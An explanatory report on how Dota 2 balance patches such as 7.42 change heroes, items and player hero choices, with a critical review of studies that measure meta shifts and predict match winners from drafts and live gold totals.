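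News reports conflict over another part of the patch, the gold that heroes receive automatically. This income used to grow during a match, but 2game.info and Adam report that it no longer does. Schock (2026), in *Valve will zähe Spätphasen verkürzen*, writes that it stops growing only after the 60th minute. Most matches end within 45 minutes, so a limit at 60 would hardly matter, while a flat income would affect nearly everyone. The flat income is better supported because the first two reports draw on Valve's notes, whereas Schock relied on PCGamesN's coverage. A researcher could settle this by checking gold totals in a few recorded matches.

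All heroes now receive 50 experience points a minute automatically, but reaching level 30 takes 66,600 points instead of 64,400. The automatic points take 44 minutes to cover the extra 2,200.

Some of the changes restored old values. bo3.gg's *Patch 7.39 has been released in Dota 2* records that in May 2025 Valve delayed the first appearance of the Tormentor, a monster that teams kill for a reward, from 15 minutes to 20. Version 7.42 moved it back to 15. Older notes on SteamDB show that health per point of strength has also been 20 before, after a rise from 18. The restored values don't make old matches reliable again, because the heroes, items and map have changed since.

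The notes also didn't fully match the running game. Zouhoum reports that the follow-up, 7.42a, corrected two effects whose durations had not followed Item Potency as intended. One was the effect of Silver Edge, an item that makes its owner invisible. Matches from the first few days therefore had slightly different rules from those in the notes. Zouhoum adds that 7.42a made no balance changes to hero statistics, but bases this on Valve's list of bug fixes. Valve had published 7.42's balance changes on a separate page, so the absence of such changes from this list is only weak evidence that 7.42a made none.

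Valve's announcement of 7.42, reprinted in GaugeDB's *News and updates*, also lists other fixes, including one that ended a trick that gave unlimited gold to Meepo, a hero who controls several copies of himself. The player had to reach level 18, own three particular items and several wards, place one Meepo on the far side of the map, and cast a series of abilities while that Meepo was traveling back to the others. Each part worked as players expected, and only the exact combination produced the gold. Nobody could have discovered the trick by reading each ability's description separately, or learned of its removal from the balance notes alone.

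### Why Valve keeps rebalancing

Valve rarely explains its decisions. PC Gamer's *Dota 2's new rapid update schedule is a positive step* noted that the company employed no community teams or public relations agencies and preferred to communicate through patch notes. Adam points out that the 7.42 announcement gave no reasons for the individual changes. Valve's Steam page describes Dota as "constantly evolving", which shows that the company regards change as part of the product but doesn't explain any particular decision.

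A patch can weaken the heroes and items that professionals rely on and strengthen those they ignore. Before patch 7.41d, Tiny was the carry that professionals picked most and one of the most successful. GosuGamers reports that the patch weakened him overall and strengthened several heroes that teams were ignoring, including Mirana, Leshrac and Anti-Mage. Valve also weakened Helm of the Dominator, an item that lets its owner take control of a creep, in the first patch after The International 2025, where it had shaped strategy throughout the tournament.

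Valve also has reason to protect ordinary players from overpowered heroes that professional captains can ban. In an article about the fortnightly schedule, Red Bull complained that bans in the most popular public mode were largely random, so they could face the same overpowered hero for months. Frequent patches limited how long players had to wait for a fix.

Valve also patches the game to prevent boredom. PC Gamer described how players settle into fixed routines when the rules stay the same for a long time. On this view, Valve would have to keep changing even a perfectly balanced game, so researchers can't expect the rules to settle.

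If Valve targets whatever is winning, a model trained before a patch will tend to exaggerate the differences between heroes after it. Valve is most likely to weaken the heroes the model rates highest, and those the model rates lowest are the most likely to improve. Popularity complicates this, because Valve may also weaken a hero that many people choose but that wins no more than half the time.

### Effects on heroes the notes leave out

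Many items share parts, so changing the price of one part can affect several purchases. In 7.40, Valve cut the price of Shadow Amulet from 1,000 gold to 900. This made Shadow Blade and Silver Edge, which both contain it, 100 gold cheaper. Glimmer Cape also contains it, but Valve raised its recipe cost by 100 gold, so the total stayed the same. Every hero who relies on Shadow Blade could now get it slightly sooner, although none of these changes appear in the hero sections of the patch notes.

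A change to an item can also end a strategy that only a few heroes use. Divine Rapier increases the damage of its owner's spells, and until patch 7.41e a player who bought several copies got the bonus from each. This was especially useful to Zeus, whose strongest spell hits every enemy hero on the map. As rdy.gg explains, he could stay safely in his own base and cast it repeatedly with the help of another item. Valve weakened Zeus when it stopped the bonuses from stacking.

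Valve also weakened Zeus directly in 7.41e, so a fall in his win rate wouldn't show how much was due to the change to Divine Rapier. A program that searched the patch notes for his name would find the direct changes but miss the item change. To catch both, it would need to know who buys Divine Rapier and why. Match records can show who buys it, but only in games played before the patch, when buying several copies still made sense.

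## How players change their choices after a patch

Most committed players look up what has changed when a patch comes out, and many then pick different heroes. Zhang and Keegan counted hero picks in the 30 days before and after each of 11 major patches, from 6.78 in May 2013 to 6.88 in June 2016, and surveyed players about how they choose heroes. They concluded that larger patches cause larger changes in behavior. The counts and the survey both suggest that patches change which heroes people pick, but the evidence that larger patches have a larger effect is weak.

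The counts come from 532,057,466 matches in modes where people choose heroes freely. Zhang and Keegan's abstract gives the number as 53 million, which must be a slip. Their figures for the separate patches add up to about 545 million, more than the full total, because the periods around the last two patches overlap by 12 days.

### Measuring a shift in the meta

Zhang and Keegan reduced each day to a list of how often people picked each hero. They then compared days using cosine similarity, which for two lists *x* and *y* is

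cos(*x*, *y*) = Σ*x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / (√Σ*x*ᵢ² × √Σ*y*ᵢ²)

Each day's heroes are compared with those on the 30th day after the patch, by which time players were expected to have settled on new habits. The result is 1 if the heroes appear in the same proportions on both days and 0 if the two days have no heroes in common, regardless of the total number of matches.

They also calculated each day's Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it measures how unevenly picks are spread over *n* heroes with an average of *x̄* picks each:

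*G* = ΣΣ|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

It is 0 if every hero is equally popular and approaches 1 as a few heroes take nearly all the picks. An imaginary game with three heroes and 100 picks a day shows how the measures differ.

| Day | Hero A | Hero B | Hero C | Similarity to day 30 | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before the patch | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Day after the patch | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
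| Day 30 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

When the patch strengthens hero A, players rush to try it, and the Gini coefficient rises. It later returns to its old value, even though A and C have swapped places in popularity. Only the cosine similarity shows that the favorites on day 30 differ from those before the patch.

Each day's picks are compared with those on day 30, so the curve has to reach 1 on day 30 whether or not players have settled. Even if picks kept drifting at a steady pace for months, day 29 would resemble day 30 more closely than day 1 did. The method can therefore measure how far picks moved within a month, but it can't establish that they stopped moving.

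In *Metagaming and metagames in Esports*, Kokkinakis, York and colleagues (2021) suggest using the Fano factor, the variance of the counts divided by their average. They interpret a large value to mean that players have many good options, but for counts of picks per hero it means the opposite. The factor is zero when all heroes are equally popular, and in the example above it rises from 4.7 to 32.7 when picks become concentrated on hero A. It also doubles if people play twice as many matches, so the Gini coefficient is better for comparing days.

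### What players say they do

Zhang and Keegan received 449 valid survey responses, though they mention 437 later in the paper. Of these players, 98.9 percent said they look for information when a patch comes out, and 89.5 percent said they adjust their hero picks. The survey also asked how they choose heroes in general and after a patch. The percentages below are selected from a longer list and add up to more than 100 because people could give several reasons.

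| Reason for picking a hero | In general | After a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Fills a role the team needs | 47.4% | 36.5% |
| The player has the most experience with it | 35.6% | 26.7% |
| Best counter to the other team's heroes | 33.6% | 18.9% |
| Feels strongest in this patch | 14.0% | 44.3% |
| Complements a teammate's hero | 9.8% | 9.1% |

After a patch, a hero's strength goes from a minor reason for picking it to the most common one, and the share of players who say they pick heroes to counter the other team falls by almost half. Players may not yet know which match-ups have changed. If they choose heroes the way they say they do, matches from the first days of a version contain fewer deliberate counters than later ones, so a model trained on those early matches has less chance to learn how heroes counter each other.

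In the survey, 85.7 percent of players said they were more likely to play a buffed hero, while 64.2 percent said they were less likely to play a nerfed one. Players also reported reacting to items, with 56.6 percent saying they change heroes because of item changes, which is consistent with the indirect effects described earlier.

Yet 56.7 percent also agreed that they play heroes regardless of buffs and nerfs. Zhang and Keegan suggest that players go back to a favorite when someone else has picked or banned the buffed hero. Switching can also lower a player's chance of winning. In *Drafting for the Players*, Segan, Pysher and Lipson (2026) found that experienced players of Heroes of the Storm do about 7 percentage points worse than predicted from the draft on a hero they have never played. If Dota 2 is similar, a player who switches from a familiar hero to a new one that a patch has improved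 by 3 points will probably lose more often at first.

Players' inexperience with a hero also makes its first win rates after a patch hard to interpret. Suppose a buff raises a hero's win rate by 3 percentage points for players of equal experience, but half of the people now playing the hero have never played it before and their win rate is 7 points lower than that of experienced players. The hero's average win rate falls by half a point, even though the hero has become stronger.

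The survey can't show how the typical player behaves. Zhang and Keegan recruited their respondents through Reddit, Twitter and Discord, where people go to discuss the game, and 88.8 percent of them had played for more than 1,000 hours. Casual players probably follow patches less closely.

Kwak (2026), in *When the Rule-Maker Runs the World Championship*, measured how much professional teams' picks and bans shift after balance changes in League of Legends, where heroes are called champions. An AI model classified 1,090 changes to champions as buffs, nerfs or neither, and Kwak compared how often teams picked or banned each champion at ten world championships with how often they did in the regional games beforehand. The rate rose by 7.8 percentage points on average for buffed champions and fell by 12.6 for nerfed ones. Nerfs had the larger effect, possibly because Riot, the game's developer,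 mostly weakens champions that teams already pick or ban often, so their rates have more room to fall. The correlation between the size of a change and the shift in picks and bans was 0.42, so the changes account for only about 18 percent of the variation.

### Scoring the severity of a patch

To compare patches, Zhang and Keegan created a patch severity index. They sorted the changes in each patch into seven categories and asked survey respondents to divide 100 points among the categories according to how much each affects their play. The median number of points given to a category became its weight. The table shows the calculation for 6.86, the most severe patch, and 6.88, the least severe.

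| Category | Weight | Changes in 6.86 | Changes in 6.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroes | 25 | 89 | 75 |
| Items | 15 | 53 | 7 |
| Economy | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Experience | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Map | 10 | 47 | 0 |
| Neutral and lane creeps | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Other | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Weighted total ÷ 100 | | 36.65 | 19.80 |
| Severity index | | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The index is each total divided by the largest one. Its main weakness is that it counts each hero and item once, however much Valve changed it. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Dota 2 V6.86 Brings New Hero, Big Balance Changes*, five heroes had an ability replaced in 6.86. Each counts the same in the index as a hero with one slightly altered number.

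### What players picked

The next table gives the results for all 11 patches. "Distance" is 1 minus the cosine similarity to day 30, so a larger number means that players' picks differed more from those a month after the patch.

| Patch | Changes | Severity | Distance, day before | Distance, day after | Gini, day before | Gini, day after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.78 | 121 | 0.69 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.274 | 0.269 |
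| 6.79 | 158 | 0.84 | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.299 | 0.316 |
| 6.80 | 101 | 0.59 | 0.020 | 0.187 | 0.318 | 0.386 |
| 6.81 | 94 | 0.59 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.331 | 0.333 |
| 6.82 | 153 | 0.81 | 0.019 | 0.076 | 0.324 | 0.357 |
| 6.83 | 102 | 0.60 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.355 | 0.354 |
| 6.84 | 190 | 0.96 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.410 | 0.383 |
| 6.85 | 134 | 0.80 | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.367 | 0.371 |
| 6.86 | 212 | 1.00 | 0.045 | 0.110 | 0.393 | 0.440 |
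| 6.87 | 189 | 0.90 | 0.185 | 0.180 | 0.400 | 0.415 |
| 6.88 | 82 | 0.54 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.416 | 0.413 |

Zhang and Keegan expected a temporary disruption, in which players try unusual heroes and then abandon most of them. Picks followed this pattern after patches 6.80, 6.82 and 6.86, when they resembled day-30 picks much less on the day after the patch than on the day before it. After 6.81 the difference was tiny. After the other seven patches, picks were at least slightly closer to day-30 picks on the first day. The gap halved overnight after 6.85 but hardly shrank after 6.87, so players made most of their adjustment to 6.87 later in the month.

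Picks became more concentrated overnight after seven of the 11 patches, which fits the survey's finding that people pick whatever feels strongest. Concentration also grew over the three years, from 0.274 before patch 6.78 to 0.413 after 6.88, a rise about twice as large as the biggest overnight change.

Patches that change similar numbers of heroes can draw very different responses from players. Valve changed 89 heroes in 6.86 and 75 in 6.88, but the distance on the day after the patch was 0.110 for 6.86 and only 0.009 for 6.88. Patch 6.86 also changed the map and dozens of items, and it introduced a new hero, Arc Warden, whom many people wanted to try.

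Some heroes may also gain or lose popularity even when a patch doesn't change them. Zhang and Keegan say this happened with Zeus and Sniper, which became more popular after patch 6.86 although it did not change them. This contradicts an earlier passage in the same case study, which attributes the rise of both heroes to buffs or reworked abilities.

Even if Zeus's abilities had stayed the same in patch 6.86, some players might have picked him to see or show off his new cosmetic items. *The Fractured Guardian*, Valve's announcement of the patch, advertises a set that gave him a new voice, new visual effects and a cloud chariot. A model that treated popularity as a sign of strength would overestimate his strength because of those picks.

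### Do larger patches cause larger changes?

Zhang and Keegan ran four tests of whether severity is related to behavioral change, and none gave a statistically significant result at the usual 5 percent level. The strongest correlation is between severity and the distance on the day before the patch (*r* = 0.54, *p* = 0.083). If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still appear about 8 percent of the time. The correlation with the distance on the day after is weaker (*r* = 0.29, *p* = 0.393). They nevertheless call the relationship significant in their conclusion.

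With only 11 patches, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be significant, so the study could easily miss a real relationship of moderate strength. Leaving out one patch, 6.87, also raises the correlation from 0.54 to 0.80, which would be significant. That patch has more than three times the day-before distance of any other. But the higher correlation is weak evidence for the trend if 6.87 is left out because it doesn't fit.

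Changes to the draft may explain why patches 6.87 and 6.80 both had an unusually large distance on the day after release. Patch 6.87 changed how players pick and ban heroes, and 6.80 changed the timing of the draft. Players may have picked differently because the draft had changed, even if they thought the heroes were as strong as before.

The survey weights don't seem to help either. An unweighted count of the changes in each patch has a correlation of 0.59 with the day-before distance, slightly higher than the 0.54 for the weighted index. The difference is too small to show that counting is better, but it gives researchers little reason to collect weights from players.

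Zhang and Keegan describe the other two tests as relating severity to changes in the Gini coefficient, and report correlations of 0.30 and 0.31. But those figures match the correlations between severity and the Gini coefficient itself on the day before the patch and the day after. The day-before correlation can't show an effect of the patch, because players made those picks before it came out. The correlation between severity and the overnight change in the Gini coefficient is only 0.02.

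Even a strong correlation would leave the cause uncertain, because no players stayed on the old version as a comparison group. For most patches, the similarity of hero picks to those on day 30 was steady in the weeks before, which makes it more likely that the patch caused the later shift. But picks also shifted sharply twice when there was no patch. Zhang and Keegan suggest a server failure and a major tournament, which could have reduced the number of matches. Fewer matches alone can't lower a cosine similarity, so the mix of heroes must have changed too, perhaps because different people were playing.

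### Effects on unpatched heroes in other games

Every match has as many winners as losers, so the average win rate over all picks is always 50 percent. If one hero wins more often after a buff, other heroes have to win less often. The effect on any other hero depends on how often it appears in the same match as the buffed hero and how well the two work together.

*Heterogeneous Effects of Software Patches in a Multiplayer Online Battle Arena Game* (He, Burghardt and colleagues, 2021) examines how 62 League of Legends patches affected different teams, using 437,000 matches from 2014 to 2016. It compares matches before and after each patch using a causal tree, a method that divides teams into groups whose results changed by different amounts. The method might, for instance, separate teams with a certain champion from those without it, then divide each group again.

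Riot strengthened the League of Legends champion Lucian in patch 4.12, and the win rate of teams with him rose by about 5 percentage points. Riot did not change Nami, but her overall win rate rose by 4.2 points, which could be due to chance. On teams with Lucian but without the champion Rengar, her win rate rose by 23 points, or by 18 according to another passage in the paper. For patch 4.20, the most informative way to divide teams was by whether they included Jinx, whom Riot had also left unchanged.

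Lucian's win rates also show how rivals affect each other. Players usually use him and Vayne in the same role and lane, and across the 62 patches, one tended to win less when the other won more (a correlation of −0.46).

The largest of these effects are probably overestimated, because searching many groups for the biggest differences tends to find some that are partly luck. He and colleagues used a separate validation set to reduce this problem. *Drafting for the Players* gives a better idea of the usual effect. Segan and colleagues compared heroes' win rates in Heroes of the Storm in separate 90-day periods, correcting for luck. For heroes that the patch notes left alone, the correlation was 0.95 with three months between the periods and 0.91 with a year between them. For heroes changed at least twice, it was between 0.75 and 0.80.

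These unchanged heroes are close to the comparison group that the Dota 2 study lacked. Their win rates shifted, but much less than those of heroes the developers kept changing. However, 90-day averages would hide a brief surge just after a patch, and a hero's popularity can change a lot while its win rate stays the same.

He and colleagues also examined whether patches affect good and bad players differently, which Zhang and Keegan couldn't do because they pooled all skill levels. They write in their abstract that the gap between good and bad players grows after a patch, but their estimates, though in that direction, narrowly miss statistical significance. The only player characteristic with a significant effect was the length of the break since the last match; rested players got more kills after a patch.

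Both findings depend on treating the people who play before and after a patch as comparable. He and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong, because players change champions in response to buffs and nerfs. The study also measured kills and wins rather than how quickly players adapt, so it doesn't show whether experts find the new meta sooner than beginners.

### How long a meta takes to settle

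Kokkinakis and colleagues describe the meta as a cycle in which players experiment, then settle on a few strategies until a patch or a new strategy starts the cycle again. They give no fixed length for any stage and say players may work out one part of the map much sooner than another. Zhang and Keegan assumed that 30 days were enough for players to adapt, but their method can't test that assumption.

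A follow-up patch can also arrive before players have finished adjusting to the last one. Kokkinakis and colleagues collected more than 35,000 matches from the highest ranks and counted the picks and bans of four heroes after patch 7.23. Void Spirit and Snapfire, which Valve had just added, were picked and banned much more often than the other two. Snapfire later overtook Void Spirit, possibly because Valve had weakened Void Spirit more. Some of what looks like players settling on their choices may therefore be a response to further changes.

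Players don't all settle on a single meta. Different heroes do well at different skill levels, and professional teams practice in private against others in their region, so regions develop different habits. Win rates alone can mislead. Kokkinakis and colleagues reproduce statistics in which Death Prophet won 68 percent of her matches at the highest ranks, but players picked her in fewer than 6 percent of matches at those ranks. Kokkinakis and colleagues suggest that players saved her for matches that suited her, or that only a few specialists had mastered her.

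Players can change the meta even when Valve doesn't change the game. *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes* (2024) describes how they keep inventing strategies to beat the popular ones. If heroes counter one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, this can continue indefinitely, because each newly popular hero makes its counter more attractive. Practice slows the process, because a team that has spent weeks on one strategy loses some of the benefit of that practice when it switches.

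Over several years, patches and changes in players' tastes can alter which heroes are most popular. *Sequential Item Recommendation in the MOBA Game Dota 2* (2022) compares matches from 2015 with a much more recent set. Windranger, the most popular hero in the older matches, was only 20th in the newer ones, while Ogre Magi rose from 40th to first. Because many patches were released between the two sets, the comparison can't separate the effects of patches from changes in players' tastes.

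For recent versions, the evidence comes mostly from the gaming press. NAVI's *Patch 7.38 sets new trends* (2025) reports that Dragon Knight's win rate in public matches rose from about 48 to 54 percent after that patch, and had been even higher in the first few days. A bug that doubled some of his magic damage probably caused much of the increase. A model trained on that first week would have included the bug's effect in its estimate of the hero's strength, even though Valve was likely to fix the bug.

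Professional players may barely change their habits after a small patch. GosuGamers' *Dota 2 patch 7.32e shows no changes in hero preferences* found that professionals favored the same heroes as before, apart from Lina. esports.gg's *Viewers are there, the game isn’t* says the professional meta stayed stale through three versions of 7.38. So someone modeling professional drafts could lose useful data by discarding every match played before the latest small patch.

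## Predicting the winner from match records

Draft models predict the winner of a Dota 2 match using only what is known when the draft ends. Live models also use the state of the match, such as each team's gold, and update their predictions every minute. Draft models are right about 60 percent of the time, while the better-tested live models are right about 75 percent of the time 20 minutes into a match. Patches affect them differently because a draft model relies on the heroes' identities, while a live model can rely on running totals.

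### Turning a draft into a probability

One-hot encoding gives each hero a separate column, so the model doesn't treat hero 40 as twice hero 20. In an example from Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues, the first hero in a game with four heroes becomes (1,0,0,0) and the second (0,1,0,0). To encode a draft, researchers can put one list per team side by side, or use a single list with 1 for heroes on one team, −1 for heroes on the other and 0 for the rest. OpenML's *Dota2-Games-Results-Data-Set* (2023) uses the single list, so each match has five 1s and five −1s.

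Logistic regression then learns a weight *w* for each column *x*. The game calls its two sides Radiant and Dire. As in the earlier model with one strength per hero, Radiant's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where

*z* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The constant *w*₀ accounts for any advantage of playing on the Radiant side. In an imaginary game with five heroes and two players per team, Radiant picks A and C, Dire picks B and D, and *w*₀ is 0.05.

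| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.15 |
| This draft | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Here *z* = 0.05 + 0.30 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.35, which gives Radiant a 59 percent chance of winning. A live model could add a column for Radiant's gold lead in thousands, with a weight of, say, 0.2. If Dire were 5,000 gold ahead, *z* would fall to −0.65 and Radiant's chance to 34 percent.

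After a patch, this model would have no weight for a new hero F and would keep the old weight for a reworked hero A. It could still use the gold column in both cases, though that column's weight might no longer be right.

### How much a draft reveals

Agarwala and Pearce (2014) trained a logistic regression on 40,000 matches ranging from low to high skill. It correctly predicted the winner in 62 percent of matches, according to the literature review in *Win Prediction in Multi-Player Esports* by Hodge, Devlin and colleagues (2021). Agarwala and Pearce also grouped heroes by their average performance across all players to try to identify team strategies. According to Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues, these averages were too coarse to produce accurate predictions.

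The much larger study by Semenov and colleagues used 5,071,858 matches and separated players by skill. Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues summarize its results as about 71 percent at normal skill and 64 percent at very high skill. Hodge and colleagues note that Semenov's group measured AUC, although these percentages look like accuracies. If the model's scores follow a bell curve for both winners and losers, AUCs of 0.71 and 0.64 correspond to accuracies of about 65 and 60 percent.

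The two figures also come from different methods. The higher one comes from a factorization machine and the lower one from naive Bayes, which treats each hero as a separate piece of evidence, so some of the gap may reflect the method rather than the players' skill. Yashkov and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, give a better comparison. They estimate that the draft supplies at least 10 percent of the information needed to know the winner at normal skill, and at least 6 percent at very high skill.

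Skilled players probably draft more evenly. They avoid weak combinations and choose heroes that counter the other team, so the two teams' totals in the logistic model are close and the prediction stays near 50 percent. Hodge and colleagues give this explanation for one of their earlier experiments, in which hero combinations predicted the winner in only 55.8 percent of professional matches. The small sample may also explain part of the poor result, because 1,933 replays are too few to learn much about combinations of 113 heroes.

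People find the task hard too. Segan and colleagues asked nine highly ranked Heroes of the Storm players to pick the winners of 570 real games. The players were right 60 percent of the time for games at the lowest skill level but did no better than chance at higher levels, where draft models score 57 to 58 percent.

### Adding the players' histories

A model that uses only the draft treats an expert's Anti-Mage the same as a beginner's. In *Trouncing in Dota 2*, Viggiato and Bezemer (2020) also used players' past records. They represented each of 55,287 professional matches, played from October 2012 to May 2020, with 457 numbers, including the heroes, their starting attributes, and each player's past win rate, both overall and with the chosen hero. Players' overall win rates were the most important inputs.

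Viggiato and Bezemer also took each hero's attributes from the game version the match was played on, so if Valve changed a hero's health, the inputs for later matches reflected the change. But the one-hot columns for hero identity stayed the same, and the inputs did not describe what the heroes' abilities did.

Viggiato and Bezemer's best model had an AUC of 0.65 for regular matches, 0.78 for those with the most lopsided scores and 0.86 for the shortest tenth, which lasted 6 to 21 minutes. The 0.86 model couldn't forecast matches, because nobody knows beforehand that a match will end so quickly. Short matches are probably easier to predict because they tend to pit a strong team against a weak one. The regular group leaves out many of these easy matches, so 0.65 probably understates how well the method would do on all matches. The definition of the regular group is also unclear. They say it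 contains matches from the middle half for both length and score difference, yet it holds 66 percent of all their matches.

The most careful recent work on players' histories comes from Heroes of the Storm. In *Drafting for the Players*, Segan and colleagues begin with a draft-only probability *W* for team A and adjust it:

logit P(A wins) = *c*₀ + *c*₁ logit *W* + *c*₂(*S*_A − *S*_B) + *c*₃(*R*_A − *R*_B)

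The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). *S* adds up how much better or worse each player on a team should do with the chosen hero than expected from the draft. *R* is based on the players' ratings, and the researchers fit the weights *c* to past games.

Estimating *S* is the hard part because a short record is mostly luck. One simple rule that fits the data well multiplies a player's past advantage by games / (games + 180). A player who has done 10 percentage points better than expected is then credited with 2.5 points after 60 games and 8 points after 720. The full model learns a more flexible version of this rule and also uses statistics such as damage and healing.

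Segan and colleagues fixed all the weights before patch 2.57, then tested the model on 84,658 games played on that patch. The model predicted 57.2 percent of winners from the draft alone and 62.7 percent when player information was added. On earlier games, the largest single gain came from adding how often each player had played each hero. Adding only the players' ratings helped by at most 0.6 percentage points, because the game already tries to match teams of equal rating. All the player information together added 4.8 points in the lowest tier and 7.0 in Diamond, a high tier. Player histories may therefore be especially useful in skilled Dota 2 matches, where the draft is less predictive of the winner.

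With the players included, the model predicted the winner correctly in 63.1 percent of games from the spring of 2026, 62.9 percent of summer games and 62.7 percent of games after the patch, so it hardly got worse. But Segan and colleagues updated the players' records every day, and they excluded 7,341 games with the patch's new hero because the model could not represent it. The patch was also a much easier test than one like Dota 2's 7.42, which changed almost every hero.

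Most of these studies compare their models with a coin flip or with other models. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) uses a harder benchmark, Polymarket betting prices for the same professional games. Bettors can account for the latest patch and recent changes to a team, so a model that matches their prices has probably learned more than the average strength of each side.

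### Predicting during play

Hodge and colleagues built a live model that ignores hero identities. For each team it uses six running totals: damage dealt, kills, last hits, damage to towers, experience, and net worth, which is a team's unspent gold plus the value of its items. It also uses the difference between the teams' totals and the change in each total since the previous minute. The researchers trained a separate model for every minute from the 5th to the 57th, each using the latest five minutes of play.

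The training replays dated from 27 March to 14 July 2017. Of the 5,744 replays collected, about a quarter were professional and the rest came from roughly the top 4 percent of public players. At the 20-minute mark, the best model correctly predicted 77.5 percent of winners in the most recent third of these matches. On 186 matches from The International that August, the best result was 74.6 percent. The difference in the teams' net worth alone gave up to 76.4 and 72.4 percent respectively, so the other totals added only one or two points.

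The system ran live in October 2017 at ESL One Hamburg, a large professional tournament. Its accuracy over 28 games varied between 70 and 90 percent, depending on the minute of the game at which it made the prediction. The figure in the paper's abstract is 85 percent after five minutes, or about 24 correct predictions out of 28. With so few games, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69 to 94 percent. The results from the 186 matches at The International are a better guide, even though they come from later in the game.

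A live model does better as a match goes on because less can still change. Suppose a match always lasts 40 minutes, the lead shifts by a random amount each minute, and whoever is ahead at the end wins. When a fraction *t* of the match is over, the leader goes on to win with probability

1/2 + arcsin(√*t*) / π

| Minute | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 5 | 62% |
| 20 | 75% |
| 30 | 83% |
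| 35 | 88% |

The random model's value at 20 minutes is close to what Hodge and colleagues measured. At five minutes, real models have done better than the random model. Hodge and colleagues' review lists 72 percent for *Real-time eSports Match Result Prediction* (2017), which studied 20,631 very-high-skill matches and also used players' histories. In the contest that Yashkov and colleagues describe, data from the first five minutes gave an AUC of 0.8, well above the AUC from the draft alone. The random model assumes equal teams, but in real matches the stronger team is more likely to take an early lead. Early gold also buys items that help a team earn more.

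Predicting the winner late in a real match is harder than the table suggests. Matches have no fixed length, so the easy cases have already ended by 45 minutes. On matches from The International, accuracy generally rose until the 35th minute, dipped, recovered around the 40th and fell again from the 45th.

Makarov and colleagues (2018) built separate models for five roles and combined them. In their review, Hodge and colleagues report that this approach was 72 percent accurate halfway through professional matches, while Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues report AUCs from 0.73 to 0.90, depending on the inputs. A broadcaster couldn't use the halfway figure directly, because the midpoint of a match is known only after it ends. Hodge and colleagues also list the study among those that used players' final gold and experience. Those totals aren't available until the match is over, so the highest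 AUCs may not measure forecasting.

### Why gold may outlast hero identities

Gold and experience totals summarize what the heroes have achieved, regardless of which heroes were picked. If Valve weakens a hero, the team that picked it tends to earn less, so a live model's input reflects the change even without any data about the patch. A new hero earns gold like any other, so it needs no new input column. If a patch gives every player an extra 10 gold a minute, both teams' totals rise but the difference between them stays the same.

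How much a lead matters can still change. Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues point out that a model trained when teams fought constantly would predict many kills, and might be wrong about matches played after players started avoiding fights. Such a model also can't account for whether the heroes in a match benefit from fighting or from avoiding fights to collect gold. Two teams may have equal gold while one has heroes who will use it better late in the match.

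Hodge and colleagues noticed such changes between their datasets. The most useful input was the difference in kills in the earlier, smaller dataset and the difference in net worth in the later one. Matches of 50 minutes or longer made up 26.5 percent of the professional games in the earlier set but 11.1 percent of those at The International. The datasets also differ in size and in the mix of players, so patches may not be the cause. Hodge and colleagues did not train on one major version and test on the next, so it is plausible, but untested in their study, that gold totals keep predicting the winner across versions.

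### What a random split hides

Researchers test a model on matches it wasn't trained on. In a random split, they draw these matches from the whole period the data cover. Viggiato and Bezemer used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the matches into ten random groups and tests the model on each group after training it on the other nine. Because their data cover almost eight years, a test match from 2015 usually has training matches from shortly before and after it. The score therefore measures how well the model predicts matches played on versions of the game in its training data, but gives little indication of its accuracy on the next version.

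A chronological split uses earlier matches for training and later ones for testing. For example, a hero might win 55 percent of matches before a patch and 45 percent after it. With a random split of equal numbers of matches from before and after the patch, the model learns a win rate of 50 percent, which is uninformative but fairly harmless. With a split at the patch, it learns 55 percent and favors the hero in test matches, where the hero loses more often than it wins.

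A model's accuracy can fall over time even when the rules stay the same. In a study of draft search by Segan and colleagues, a model predicted the winner in 57.5 percent of randomly held-out games but 56.8 percent of later games on the same balance build. The samples are large enough that the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. It is small, but it removes about a tenth of the model's advantage over a coin flip.

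The next table shows what each study's test covered. Hodge and colleagues criticize earlier research in general for collecting matches across major patches, so Agarwala and Pearce, and Makarov and colleagues, may have tested on more than one version. Semenov and colleagues' matches probably share a major version, since Chen and colleagues, who reused some of them, date those to February and March 2016, between patches 6.86 and 6.87.

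| Study | Main input | Score | Versions in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwala and Pearce | Draft | 62% | Possibly several |
| Semenov and colleagues | Draft | AUC about 0.7 | Probably the same major version |
| Makarov and colleagues | Match statistics | 72% halfway | Possibly several |
| Hodge and colleagues | Live totals | 75–78% at 20 minutes | Later matches, no major rule change reported |
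| Viggiato and Bezemer | Draft and players | AUC 0.65, regular matches | Many, mixed at random |
| Segan and colleagues (Heroes of the Storm) | Draft and players | 62.7% | Test on a later patch |

A careless split can also let a match's result leak into its own inputs. Suppose a researcher calculates the win rate of every pair of heroes from the full dataset before setting aside test matches. If a pair appears in only one match, its win rate is either 0 or 100 percent, which is the result of that match. Segan and colleagues avoided this in their study of draft search by calculating the statistics for each training game from other games. When they skipped this step, the model became overconfident.

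Data leakage may explain some of the highest reported scores. In a 2015 project listed in Hodge and colleagues' review, Kalyanaraman predicted 91 percent of winners before play began, using 15,146 very-high-skill matches and sets of heroes associated with winning. That figure is as suspicious as the 98 percent Losada-Rodríguez and colleagues reported.

### Prediction tools in public use

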